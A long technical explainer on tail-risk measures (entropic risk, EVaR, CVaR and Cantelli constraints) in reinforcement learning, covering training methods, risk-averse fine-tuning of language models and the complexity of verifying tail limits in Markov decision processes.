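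*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that applying entropic risk at each step and discounting the result restores a stationary optimal policy. An agent using this method always takes the safer gamble in Jaquette's example, but the resulting value is no longer the entropic risk of the total.

For averages, a discount factor of 90% is equivalent to a 90% chance that the run continues after each step. Su and colleagues show that this equivalence does not hold under entropic risk. In the model with steps that cost 0.2, the discounted total is always 2, so it carries no risk at any θ, while the undiscounted model with random stopping can have infinite risk. Discounting is therefore a poor substitute for a random run length if the operator is worried about long runs.

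### The exponential tail bound

Markov's inequality also applies to exp(θC), which gives

P(C ≥ t) = P(exp(θC) ≥ exp(θt)) ≤ E[exp(θC)] / exp(θt) = exp(θ(ρ_θ(C) − t)).

By the Chernoff bound, a limit ρ_θ(C) ≤ d guarantees that P(C ≥ t) ≤ exp(θ(d − t)). This bound falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time t increases by 1/θ minutes, whereas the bounds from the average and from CVaR fall only in proportion to 1/t.

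An operator can use the bound to choose θ. Setting θ = log(1/p)/(t − d) guarantees that a cost of t has probability at most p for any agent that meets the limit d. For the operator who wanted at most a one-in-a-million chance of a 10,000-minute outage, a limit of d = 10 requires θ of about 0.0014. Agent A then scores 1, agent B 1.07 and agent C 3,427, so only agent C exceeds the limit. The CVaR limit that gave the same guarantee also excluded agent B.

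The same limit does little about smaller outages. For t = 100 the bound is 88%. With non-negative costs, applying Markov's inequality to exp(θC) − 1 improves it to

P(C ≥ t) ≤ (exp(θd) − 1) / (exp(θt) − 1),

which is 9.4% here, and an agent that costs 100 with that probability and nothing otherwise just meets the limit. A single θ gives strong control at one scale of damage and may give very little at another, so an operator who also cares about 100-minute outages needs a second limit with a larger θ.

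### Units, scale and heavy tails

The parameter θ has units of one over cost, so a value such as 0.01 is meaningless unless the unit of cost is also given. If the operator records agent B's outages in seconds and leaves θ at 0.01, its entropic risk rises from 1.7 minutes to about 92 minutes. Su and colleagues also object that θ does not relate well to familiar measures such as the quantile and CVaR. The rule above helps with choosing θ only if the operator can already name a damaging cost and an acceptable probability for it.

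Entropic risk is monotone and has the translation property, but it isn't coherent, because doubling every cost can more than double the risk. For agent B at θ = 0.01, doubling the outage from 100 to 200 minutes raises the risk from 1.7 to 6.2. The operator may want this if the longer outage is more than twice as bad, but it is a problem for anyone who checks a system in parts. Two services that each behave like agent B and always fail together have a combined risk of 6.2, although their separate risks add up to 3.4. If the costs are independent, the separate risks add up exactly to the total's risk. If they aren't, the sum of the separate risks at 2θ is an upper bound on the total's risk at θ, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

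Some cost distributions have infinite entropic risk at every θ > 0. If P(C ≥ t) = 1/t³ for all t above 1, the average cost is 1.5 and the CVaR at 5% is about 4.1, but exp(θC) has an infinite average for any θ > 0. An operator could impose a maximum cost, for instance by treating every outage as lasting at most a month. The entropic risk is then finite, but at moderate θ it depends mainly on the maximum chosen.

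### Entropic value-at-risk

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), defined in the previous section, replaces θ with a tail fraction α. Setting the exponential bound equal to α and solving for t gives t = ρ_θ(C) + log(1/α)/θ, a level that at most a fraction α of runs reach. EVaR is the lowest such level over all θ.

EVaR is never below the quantile or CVaR at the same α. The adversary in CVaR's dual form may multiply each probability by at most 1/α, so the logarithm of that factor is at most log(1/α). The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of these logarithms under the new probabilities, so it is also at most log(1/α), which is EVaR's limit. EVaR's adversary can therefore make every change that CVaR's can.

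*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists EVaR as coherent and entropic risk as not coherent. Doubling every cost doubles EVaR, because the best θ adjusts to the size of the losses, so changing from minutes to seconds only rescales the result. At α = 5%, EVaR is 1 for agent A, about 77 for agent B and about 3,980 for agent C. The best θ is near 0.058 for B and 0.0009 for C, while for A the value only approaches 1 as θ grows without limit. Su and colleagues recommend EVaR partly because it closely approximates CVaR at the same level and is therefore easy to interpret, but agents B and C both have a CVaR of 20, far below their EVaR. EVaR is much stricter than CVaR for rare, large losses, so an operator can't reuse a limit chosen for CVaR.

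The policy with the lowest EVaR can be found by minimising over policies and over θ, in either order. This avoids the recursion over risk levels that failed for EVaR in the previous section. Su and colleagues solve the entropic problem for each θ on a finite grid and keep the best result. They space the grid so that the penalty log(1/α)/θ falls by a chosen tolerance δ from one point to the next. For any θ between two points, the lower point has no higher entropic risk and a penalty at most δ larger, so using the grid raises the minimum by at most δ. Each entropic problem has a stationary optimal policy, and under the earlier conditions so does the EVaR problem.

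The agent then needs no record of past cost or of a remaining tail fraction, but it must keep the θ that was best at the start. EVaR itself is still time inconsistent, so an agent that reapplied the same α midway could arrive at a different θ and plan.

Su and colleagues tested the method on a gambler who has a 68% chance of winning each bet, may quit at any time and must stop at 7 units. At α = 20%, the best policy is to quit immediately. At 40%, it is to bet one unit at a time and quit when only one unit is left, so simulated runs ended with 1 or 7 units. At 90%, it is to bet more heavily, and runs ended in ruin or with 7 units.

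### Opponents and exact answers

Baier and colleagues extend the memoryless result to turn-based stochastic games, where the agent and an opponent each control some of the states. Such a game can also describe an MDP whose probabilities are uncertain, with the opponent choosing among their possible values. They prove that both players have optimal deterministic strategies that depend only on the current state. An opponent that remembers the whole run can therefore do no more damage than one that fixes its choice in each state beforehand.

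The proof requires non-negative rewards. Each factor exp(−θr) then lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as the probability of surviving a step, and the problem becomes one of reaching or avoiding certain states. For non-negative costs, the factor exp(θc) is 1 or more and can't be a probability, so the result doesn't directly apply to a game in which the agent limits its cost.

In their setting, Baier and colleagues ask how hard it is to decide whether the agent can achieve an entropic risk of at least a given threshold, where higher is better because the totals are rewards. The problem is difficult because entropic risks can be irrational, and a computer that only approximates two such numbers may never establish that they are equal. For example, a total reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability has an irrational entropic risk with base 2 and θ = 1. With base e, they show that the problem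 is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. If the base and all other inputs are rational, an algorithm can decide it using memory polynomial in the size of the input. For MDPs with integer rewards and suitably small numbers, polynomial time is enough, and for games under the same restrictions the problem is in both NP and coNP.

*On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti, 2025) has since removed the dependence on the conjecture. It proves that exponential time suffices when the base is e, θ is a fixed algebraic number and the other inputs are rational.

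Checking safety rarely requires the exact comparison, since an upper bound slightly below the limit is enough. Baier and colleagues also give an approximation method for MDPs that runs in polynomial time when θ and the base are fixed and the non-zero rewards stay within fixed bounds.

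## Training agents under a tail constraint

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can track the remaining allowance and compute the best policy. Agents built on neural networks have too many states for this, so they learn from sampled runs. The training problem is

maximise E[R] over policies π, subject to CVaR_α(C) ≤ d.

For a fixed z, this is the ordinary constrained MDP described earlier, with the average overspend E[(C − z)⁺] capped at α(d − z). Any algorithm for a limit on average cost can solve it, so the remaining difficulty is finding z.

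### The Lagrangian method

The standard approach learns z along with the policy. It turns the constraint into a penalty with weight λ ≥ 0:

L = E[R] − λ · ( z + E[(C − z)⁺]/α − d ).

The policy and z should make L as large as possible, and λ should make it as small as possible. In each round, the algorithm collects a batch of runs and makes three small adjustments:

1. **Policy:** give each run the score R − (λ/α)(C − z)⁺, and make the actions in high-scoring runs more likely.
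2. **Threshold:** raise z if more than a fraction α of the runs cost more than z, and lower it if fewer do. This moves z towards the quantile.
3. **Penalty weight:** raise λ if z plus the average excess divided by α is above d. Otherwise lower it, but never below zero.

Suppose α = 5%, d = 20, z = 10 and λ = 0.5, and 80 of 1,000 runs cost more than 10, by 15 on average. Since 8% of runs cost more than z, which is above α, z goes up. The estimate in the third step is 10 + 0.08 × 15/0.05 = 34, which is above d, so λ goes up too. A run that cost 30 loses 200 points of score, and a run that cost 9 loses none.

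Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a four-legged robot this way. They took the three updates from a 2018 paper by Yinlam Chow and three co-authors, who proved convergence to a locally optimal policy. Zeng and Dixit found the direct policy update fragile because the factor 1/α magnifies the few extreme runs, so one bad batch can ruin a policy. Their version limits how far a batch can move the policy, a technique from the widely used learning algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It also cuts runs short and uses a learned model to estimate the rest of the total cost.

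The method applies CVaR to a run's total reward, where low totals are bad. After each round, it moves the limit towards the current quantile of the rewards. CVaR is never better than that quantile, so the method keeps pushing the worst totals up, but it doesn't require a stated level of safety.

The effect of α on a real robot's reliability depended on the terrain. On a ramp it had not trained on, the robot succeeded in 70% of trials with α = 25%, 55% with α = 5% and 30% with ordinary PPO. On turf with hidden cones, the success rates were 60%, 85% and 55% respectively. Each figure comes from 15 trials, so a gap of five points is about one trial. The most cautious policy, with the smallest α, took short steps and sometimes failed to climb the ramp.

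### Mixtures and the choice of z

A Lagrangian method works well for a limit on average cost because averages mix evenly. If an agent tosses a coin between two policies, its average reward and average cost lie halfway between theirs. CVaR doesn't behave this way. Let h₁(z) and h₂(z) be the values of z + E[(C − z)⁺]/α under two policies, and let the agent follow the first with probability p. Then

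CVaR of the mixture = min over z of { p·h₁(z) + (1 − p)·h₂(z) } ≥ p·CVaR₁ + (1 − p)·CVaR₂.

The inequality holds because the mixture must use one z for both policies, while each policy alone can use its own best z. This is why the coin toss between a constant cost of 20 and agent B raised the CVaR from 20 to 28.

During training, λ often makes the policy swing between too cautious and too risky. If the limit is on average cost, an operator can mix policies from different rounds until the average meets it. Mixing is unreliable under a CVaR limit because the mixture may break the limit even when every policy in it complies, so the operator has to select a single policy and measure its CVaR.

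Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) show in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* that, for a fixed z, the penalty method recovers the constrained optimum if some policy meets the limit with some margin. To extend this result to the search over z, they assume that the same condition holds throughout a region around the best z. Whether the extension holds without such an assumption is an open problem.

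The value of z that the search settles on can decide whether the agent causes steady small costs or rare large ones, as the example with agent B shows. With α = 5% and d = 20, setting z = 20 means that no run may cost more than 20, which admits the constant-cost policy but excludes agent B. Setting z = 0 turns the constraint into E[C] ≤ 1, so agent B is allowed and the constant-cost policy is not. An algorithm that changes z in small steps may never compare the two policies.

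### Too little data from the tail

With α = 5% and z at the quantile, at least 950 of every 1,000 runs incur no penalty, so the agent learns about its tail from 50 runs or fewer. Tangri and Calliess (2026) show in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that, under some regularity conditions, the variance of a CVaR estimate from N runs, divided by the square of the true value, is proportional to 1/(αN). Reducing α from 5% to 0.1% therefore requires 50 times as many runs for the same relative precision.

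Very rare harm is even harder to estimate. Agent C has an outage that costs 10,000 in one run out of 10,000, so its true CVaR at 5% is 20. About 90% of batches of 1,000 runs contain no outage. The estimated CVaR is then 0, and the algorithm relaxes its penalty. Most of the other batches contain one outage, which gives an estimate of 200.

*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* gives upper bounds on the data needed when the transition probabilities are unknown. For S states, A actions, T steps and step costs between 0 and 1, roughly S·A·T⁴·L²/ε² samples are enough to find a policy within ε of the lowest risk. Evaluating a given policy takes fewer samples by a factor of T. L measures how much the function inside the risk measure changes when the cost rises by one unit. For CVaR it is 1/α, so this general bound grows by a factor of 25 when α falls from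 5% to 1%. The bound assumes a simulator that can start from any state and action. It gives no practical guidance for a language-model agent whose state is its whole transcript, because S is then enormous.

### Using every run: the Cantelli constraint

Tangri and Calliess avoid estimating the tail directly. Cantelli's inequality bounds the tail of any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

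P(C ≥ μ + t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²) for any t > 0.

Setting t = d − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most α gives the constraint

μ + σ·√(1/α − 1) ≤ d.

At α = 2% the square root is 7, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. A policy that satisfies this also satisfies the CVaR and quantile limits at the same α and d. Every run with a non-zero cost helps to estimate μ and σ. The mean of C² can also be written as a sum over steps, because a step that costs c after a total of y adds c² + 2yc to the square. The agent therefore needs to track its cost so far, as before.

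Tangri and Calliess tested the method in three simulations, requiring that at most 2% of runs exceed the limit. A four-legged robot had to run fast on a limited battery (limit 150), a point-shaped robot had to reach goals among hazards (limit 100), and an agent had to cross a small frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles (limit 5.5). The baselines were PPO without a constraint, Achiam and colleagues' algorithm with a direct cap on the probability of exceeding the limit, and two methods that limit CVaR. The table gives averages over the second half of training, for 30 training runs per method.

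| Method | Battery robot: runs over limit | Reward | Goal robot: runs over limit | Reward | Frozen lake: runs over limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantelli | 0.2% | 81 | 1.1% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 0.67 |
| Probability cap | 3.0% | 203 | 6.0% | 12.1 | 4.1% | 0.96 |
| CVaR, Lagrangian | 4.8% | 48 | 4.5% | 7.3 | 35.4% | 1.0 |
| CVaR, limited steps | 3.8% | 123 | 1.5% | 6.4 | 2.0% | 0.93 |
| No constraint | 69.4% | 1,321 | 51.2% | 69.0 | 30.8% | 1.0 |

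Only the Cantelli method kept the share of runs that exceeded the limit below 2% on average in all three tasks. On the battery robot, both CVaR methods exceeded the limit in more than 2% of runs. This means they failed to meet the constraint they were trained on, because a policy that meets a CVaR limit at α = 2% can't exceed that limit in more than 2% of runs. The Cantelli method earned 60% less reward on the battery robot than the probability cap, which missed the 2% target by one percentage point.

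The Cantelli method also missed its own constraint in every training run on both robot tasks. The constraint requires the mean to be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit, but it typically ended 6.1 below in one task and 5.0 below in the other. The policies still met the 2% requirement because the inequality allows for much worse distributions than the ones that occurred. Assuming a normal distribution instead would have been dangerous, because with the same means and standard deviations it would have predicted about two million times fewer violations on the battery robot than were observed.

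The method helps only if most runs have a nonzero cost. Tangri and Calliess show that its relative variance is proportional to 1/(fN), where f is the share of runs with any cost. The battery robot uses energy in every run, so f is 100%. For agent C, f is 0.01%, and the costs in a batch without an outage have a standard deviation of zero. At α = 5%, the left-hand side of the Cantelli constraint is about 44 for agent B and 437 for agent C, so in principle the constraint can distinguish two agents that CVaR could not, but an algorithm would have to observe an outage first.

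### Total cost, step cost and remaining cost

Another way to get more data is to apply the measure to single steps. Lee and colleagues do this for *optimized certainty equivalents*, a family of measures of the form

min over z of { z + E[g(X − z)] }.

This is CVaR when g(x) = x⁺/α and entropic risk when g(x) = (exp(θx) − 1)/θ. The method defines X as the cost of one randomly chosen step, with later steps less likely to be chosen. For a fixed z, each step then contributes a separate term, and a run of 1,000 steps gives 1,000 observations, though they are not independent.

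A constraint on step costs, like the step CVaRs discussed earlier, treats independent errors the same as errors that all follow from one wrong assumption. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation of their own method in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*. The method minimises the CVaR of the cost of one period in a system that runs indefinitely, so it can't distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters of them. They recommend it where the operator cares about how often costly periods occur and how bad each one is, and they test it on machine replacement and energy storage. Lee and colleagues add that a measure on steps can be more sensitive to a rare, severe event late in a run, which discounting would almost remove from the total.

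Lee and colleagues reduced the average cost of a run to zero in four navigation tasks, where unconstrained PPO averaged between 38 and 207. Reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6 in one task and rose from 0.9 to 2.4 in another. These figures cover the last ten runs of each agent, and an agent that does harm in one run out of ten has a 35% chance of completing ten runs without harm. The cost of each step was either 0 or 1. For such costs, CVaR equals the average divided by α if harm occurs in at most a fraction α of steps, so the experiment gives little evidence about what a tail constraint adds.

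A third approach trains a network to predict the whole distribution of the remaining cost from each state and action. The network learns from single steps and can reuse old data. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove that the resulting error in CVaR is at most 1/√α times the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles. This factor is 4.5 at α = 5% and 32 at α = 0.1%. They adjust the penalty weight λ using the CVaR of the total costs of recent runs instead of the network's predictions, because a network that underestimates the tail would keep λ too low.

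However, the policy minimises a penalty on the CVaR of the *remaining* cost, with the same α in every state. This resembles the re-planning traveller, and the resulting policy may not achieve the best reward for a given CVaR of the total cost.

Keswani and colleagues compared their method with five others on ten simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25, and theirs had the lowest average cost in seven. The published results are averages, which don't show whether the tail met the limit. On a hopping robot, the average cost was 12.5 with a spread of 23 across training runs, so some of the trained policies may well have exceeded 25. In a driving simulator with a limit of 0.1, every method's average cost exceeded the limit.

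| Method | Quantity under the measure | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Dixit | total reward of a run, partly estimated | CVaR, moving limit |
| Tangri and Calliess | total cost of a run | quantile, through mean and variance |
| Lee and colleagues | cost of one step | CVaR, fixed limit |
| Wang and colleagues | cost of one period in the long run | none, minimises CVaR |
| Keswani and colleagues | total cost for λ, remaining cost for the policy | CVaR, fixed limit |

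### Language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to score well on it without drifting far from the original model. Three recent projects add tail-risk measures to this process, and all three apply them to the scores of individual responses.

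Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, first train on whole batches of responses, so that the model also learns from its successes, and then gradually narrow training to the fraction α with the lowest scores. CVaR is the objective here, not a constraint, because there is no limit to meet. In one task, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continued film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, its average sentiment score was −2.61 before fine-tuning, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse fine-tuning. For GPT-J, a larger model, the scores were −1.51 after ordinary RLHF and −1.11 after risk-averse fine-tuning. Toxicity scores also improved.

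The paper doesn't measure helpfulness directly. It reports perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 44.3 with ordinary RLHF to 47.4 with the paper's method. Lowering α from 40% to 20% raised the average score from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. In the main results, the "tail" is the hardest prompts, and scores are averaged over the responses to them, so the results don't show how bad the worst responses were.

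Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, do use a constraint. They build on Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that trains a separate model to score harm and limits the average score. They would like the new model to *dominate* a reference model, meaning its harm score is no higher at any quantile. Because this is hard to enforce, they instead add up the gaps at the quantiles where the new model is better and require the sum to reach a set value κ. Weighting the worst quantiles more heavily gives versions for CVaR and other measures.

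The sum leaves out quantiles where the new model is worse. Suppose every response of the reference model has a harm score of 10, and the new model scores 0 in 99% of responses and 1,000 in the other 1%. With the CVaR weighting at α = 5%, the gaps add up to 0.04 × 10/0.05 = 8, so the new model passes with κ = 8, even though its CVaR is 200 and the reference model's is 10. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the sum doesn't certify dominance, and their guarantee holds only if the gaps where the new model is worse vanish. They report that these gaps typically approach zero during training.

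The experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters. The harm model classified 55% of responses as safe before this training, 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% after the CVaR version. The CVaR version had lower tail harm than Safe RLHF but higher average harm, as expected of a method that concentrates on the tail. It also did worse on helpfulness, though some versions with gentler weightings roughly matched Safe RLHF. The same harm model was used in training, which favours any method that exploits its mistakes. On a separate set of adversarial prompts with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the CVaR version won 29% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 25% and tied the rest, a difference within the variation between training runs.

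Both methods fix the degree of caution during training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train one model that takes α as an input, so an operator can request more caution in medical advice than in creative writing. A small network uses α to blend several sets of adjustments to the model's parameters, which they found more reliable than writing the desired caution into the prompt. A second network predicts the threshold z for each prompt and α. In experiments with models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters, they report that the single model performs about as well as models trained separately for each α. This method also optimizes an objective without imposing a limit, and is meant to let the operator choose how much helpfulness to give up.

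Liu and colleagues compute CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. By the mixture inequality, this average can't exceed the CVaR over all responses, and it can be far below it when a few prompts cause most of the harm. If one prompt in 100 always leads to a harm score of 100 and the others always lead to a score of 0, the average of the CVaRs is 1, but the CVaR over all responses at α = 5% is 20.

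None of these experiments involves an agent that acts on an environment over many steps. Chaudhary and colleagues describe text generation as an MDP in which each word fragment is an action, but each action only adds text, and the response is scored only at the end. For the coding agent, a response might be a single command in a run of 100. If each command has a 1% chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage in the run is 63% if the errors are independent and could be as low as 1% if they always occur together. Limiting the CVaR of each response's cost also bounds the CVaR of the total, because the CVaR of a sum is at most the sum of the CVaRs. But the limit would have to hold in the situations that arise during a run, many of which result from the agent's own earlier commands. A fixed set of training prompts may contain nothing like them.

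## Proving a tail constraint in a known model

Training a policy on a tail limit does not guarantee that it meets the limit. On the battery robot in the previous section, both methods that trained on a CVaR limit broke it. But if the transition probabilities are known, a program can calculate a policy's CVaR exactly instead of estimating it from sampled runs. An operator may want to know whether a particular policy meets the limit, or whether any policy can. If no policy can meet it, further training is pointless, but the second question is usually much harder to answer.

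### Checking one policy

Once the policy is fixed, chance alone decides what happens next, and the MDP becomes a *Markov chain*. For chains in which every step costs 1 until the run ends, Meggendorfer calculates the CVaR as follows:

1. Put all the probability on the initial state and move it forward one step at a time.
2. Stop at the first step n after which at most a fraction α of runs are unfinished. This n is the quantile.
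3. Multiply the probability of being in each state after n steps by the expected remaining cost from that state, and add up the results to get Eₙ.
4. The CVaR is n + Eₙ/α.

Suppose a coding agent has caused an outage, and each minute of it costs 1. A restart ends the outage in the first minute with probability 80%. If the restart fails, each later minute has a 25% chance of ending the outage, so the expected remaining time is always 4 minutes. The share of runs still unfinished is 20% after one minute, 15% after two, 11.25% after three and 8.44% after four. With α = 10%, the calculation stops at n = 4 and gives

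CVaR = 4 + 0.0844 × 4 / 0.10 = 7.375.

A direct count gives the same result. The worst 10% of runs consist of the 8.44% that last longer than four minutes, which average eight minutes, and another 1.56% that last exactly four.

This is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with z = n, because Eₙ is the average excess of the total cost over n. Stopping at the wrong step can therefore only make the result too high. Stopping after three minutes gives 7.5, for example. (The inequality printed just before Meggendorfer's theorem would stop there, one step too early, but the paper's definition of the quantile gives the right step.)

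Upper bounds can also safely replace the expected remaining costs, and they are easy to check. Any non-negative numbers e(s) are valid bounds if, in every unfinished state s, e(s) is at least the cost of the next step plus the expected value of e in the next state. A checker can publish n and these numbers, and anyone can then confirm by arithmetic that a CVaR limit of 8 holds in the model.

A very small α requires little extra computation here. When α is one in a million, the example needs 44 steps instead of four, and the CVaR is 47.4. The unfinished share shrinks by a quarter each minute, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, whereas the number of sampled runs grows with 1/α itself.

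Some small chains take a very long time to finish. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin 20 times per round and can move on only after a round of 20 heads. This chain has only a few dozen states, but it takes about 2.4 million rounds, or 48 million tosses, for 90% of runs to get through. Meggendorfer shortens the calculation by repeatedly squaring the matrix of transition probabilities, which gives the distribution after 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. About 26 squarings are enough for this example. But the exact fractions get longer with each squaring, so the worst-case running time is still exponential in the size of the chain.

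If steps have different costs, the program has to track the accumulated cost instead of the number of steps. This can be hard even for a fixed policy whose runs never revisit a state. *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (Baier, Piribauer and Starke, 2024) studies a penalty on totals beyond a fixed threshold, which is closely related to the average excess in the CVaR formula. It proves that comparing the penalised average with a given number is PP-hard, which makes it roughly as hard as counting the solutions to a difficult puzzle. The problem is hard because the number of possible totals can grow exponentially, as with the allowance method. The paper's algorithm takes time that grows with the size of the costs rather than with their number of digits.

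### Finding the best policy

Meggendorfer gives two methods for finding the lowest CVaR any policy can achieve. Once the cost so far exceeds the quantile, the best policy minimises the expected remaining cost, as it does when an allowance is exhausted. Standard methods can calculate this minimum for every state.

The first method uses linear programming. It fixes a candidate value n for the quantile and introduces a variable for the probability that the agent is in state s at step i and takes action a. The constraints require that these probabilities follow the model's transitions from step to step, that at most a share 1 − α of runs finish before step n, and that at least that share finish by step n. The program minimises the expected cost remaining after step n. The method solves this program for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops when n exceeds the lowest CVaR found so far, because the best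 policy's quantile can't be higher than that. With small changes, the same program can optimise the average total cost under a CVaR limit.

The second method is a form of value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the run. For each state and each n, it stores all achievable pairs of the probability of finishing within n steps and the expected cost that remains afterwards. These pairs form a convex polygon. Storing only the CVaR of each state would not be enough, because all the worst runs may pass through one of the possible next states. To extend n by one step, the program averages the polygons of the possible next states for each action, then takes the convex hull of the results to allow for randomising between actions. One pass gives the lowest CVaR for several values of α.

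If the only aim is to minimise CVaR, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula shows that it is enough to store the lowest expected remainder for each state and n instead of the polygons. This is Bäuerle and Ott's allowance method without discounting. The polygons are useful if the operator also wants to limit the probability that a run takes longer than n steps.

Meggendorfer tested both methods on a consumer computer with a 10 GB memory limit, using α = 10% and a cost of 1 per step. In the grid models, a robot must reach its charging station and stand still whenever a wandering janitor comes close. The other two models describe communication protocols.

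| Model | States | Lowest average cost | Lowest CVaR | Linear programming | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, width 4 | 1,270 | 6.7 | 11.0 | 2 s | under 1 s |
| Grid, width 8 | 3,196 | 13.1 | 17.6 | 199 s | 2 s |
| Grid, width 16 | 6,396 | 19.3 | 23.6 | 2,373 s | 11 s |
| Grid, width 32 | 12,796 | 35.9 | 40.8 | over 1 hour | 221 s |
| WLAN | 87,345 | 48.0 | 62.3 | out of memory | 1 s |
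| FireWire | 138,130 | 166.2 | 167.0 | out of memory | 3 s |

Minimising the ordinary average took 15 seconds on the largest grid and at most 3 seconds on the other models, so value iteration added little time except on that grid. Models of these sizes are useful for a protocol or a simple robot, but far too small for a language-model agent.

### Why the best policy may need to count to millions

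The best policy may need exponentially many memory states in the size of the model. Meggendorfer's example works like the coin-tossing rounds above, with a choice added at the end. Suppose that after 20 heads the agent can either finish in exactly 7 steps or gamble on 1 or 11 steps with equal probability, which has a lower average of 6.

In early rounds the choice doesn't matter, because the run will finish well below the quantile either way. In late rounds the run is already in the tail, so only the average matters and the gamble is better. In between, for a suitable α near 10%, there is one round in which the gamble's bad outcome would fall in the tail but the sure option would avoid it. The agent should take the sure option there, so it has to distinguish that round from about 2.4 million earlier ones.

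A binary counter for that many rounds needs only 22 bits, although a planner that works through the rounds one by one still has millions of cases to consider. An agent that always gambles has almost the same CVaR, because only about one run in ten million reaches the choice in the critical round. An exactly optimal policy can therefore need exponential memory even when a nearly optimal one needs very little.

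### Easier and harder kinds of total

The problem is much easier if a run's result depends only on where the run ends up. Křetínský and Meggendorfer study two such cases, a single payoff on reaching a target state and the long-run average payoff per step. The quantile then has no more possible values than the model has states, so a program can try them all. It can decide in polynomial time whether some policy meets limits on the average, the quantile and the CVaR together. With several payoffs, the problem becomes NP-hard.

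A single limit of this kind never requires memory or randomisation, but a combination of limits can. Suppose one action yields 5 for certain, and another yields 10 with probability 90% and otherwise nothing. The operator requires an average of at least 6 over all runs and at least 2 over the worst 5%. Neither action meets both requirements, but choosing the second with probability 25% and the first otherwise gives averages of 6 and 2.5. If the payoff is a long-run average and the agent faces the choice repeatedly, it must choose at random once and remember the result. If it made a new random choice each time, it would eventually pick the risky action in almost every run.

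For totals of non-negative costs, the known exact methods for minimising CVaR take exponential time in the worst case, but polynomial time if the lowest CVaR is reasonably small. Meggendorfer conjectures that no algorithm can avoid exponential time in general. Known algorithms for quantile limits also take exponential time, and the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Entropic risk is computationally easier because, under mild conditions, its best policy needs no memory of earlier steps.

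### Costs of both signs and the Positivity problem

If some steps have negative costs, perhaps because the operator credits the agent for minutes of service it restores, the total can fall back below a level it has passed. An agent that has used up its allowance can earn it back, and the best action may depend on infinitely many possible values of the allowance. Piribauer and Baier (2024), in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, show that with negative costs, deciding whether any policy has a CVaR better than a given threshold is at least as hard as the *Positivity problem*, a famous open problem in number theory.

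The Positivity problem is to decide whether a sequence ever becomes negative when each term is a fixed combination of the previous few. In the Fibonacci sequence, for example, each term is the sum of the two before it. A program that computes the terms one by one will find a negative term if there is one. Otherwise it runs forever, and nobody knows a general way to tell when it can stop.

*A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) lists the general problem as still open in July 2026. Algorithms exist when each term depends on at most the previous five, and for a large class of sequences the limit is nine. The survey gives an example just beyond that limit, a sequence that begins 35, 574, 34,592. Each term is the square of the corresponding term in another sequence, minus 2ⁿ. Mathematicians can prove that the sequence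 is positive from some point on, but they can't calculate that point, so they can't rule out a negative term before it.

*Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2026) shows that an algorithm could always decide the related question of whether such a sequence contains a zero, if a strengthened conjecture about gaps between primes is true. That would not settle the Positivity problem, which is at least as hard.

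Piribauer and Baier connect sequences with policies by building an MDP in which the agent accumulates a random total before choosing between two actions. Each possible total corresponds to one term of the sequence, which equals the advantage of the first action at that total. Always taking the first action is therefore optimal exactly when no term is negative. Since they can calculate the CVaR of that policy, deciding whether any other policy beats it also decides whether any term is negative. Two-thirds of all runs end immediately with a total of 0, so the quantile at α = 50% is the same under every policy, and the problem would remain even if the quantile were given.

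An algorithm that always answers this question correctly, for every such MDP and every threshold, would solve the Positivity problem as well. But the result doesn't prove that no such algorithm exists, and it leaves several practical options open:

- **Non-negative costs.** The exponential-time methods still work. An operator can record harm as cost and useful work as a separate reward, instead of subtracting one from the other.
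- **Runs of limited length.** A run with a maximum number of steps has only finitely many possible totals, so a program can check them all, though perhaps slowly.
- **Approximation.** The hard cases involve a threshold exactly equal to the value of a particular policy, and a safety margin avoids such ties, as with entropic risk. Piribauer and Baier report approximation algorithms for related quantities, such as the average total among runs that reach a goal, but not for CVaR itself.

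### A reachability check on a trained network

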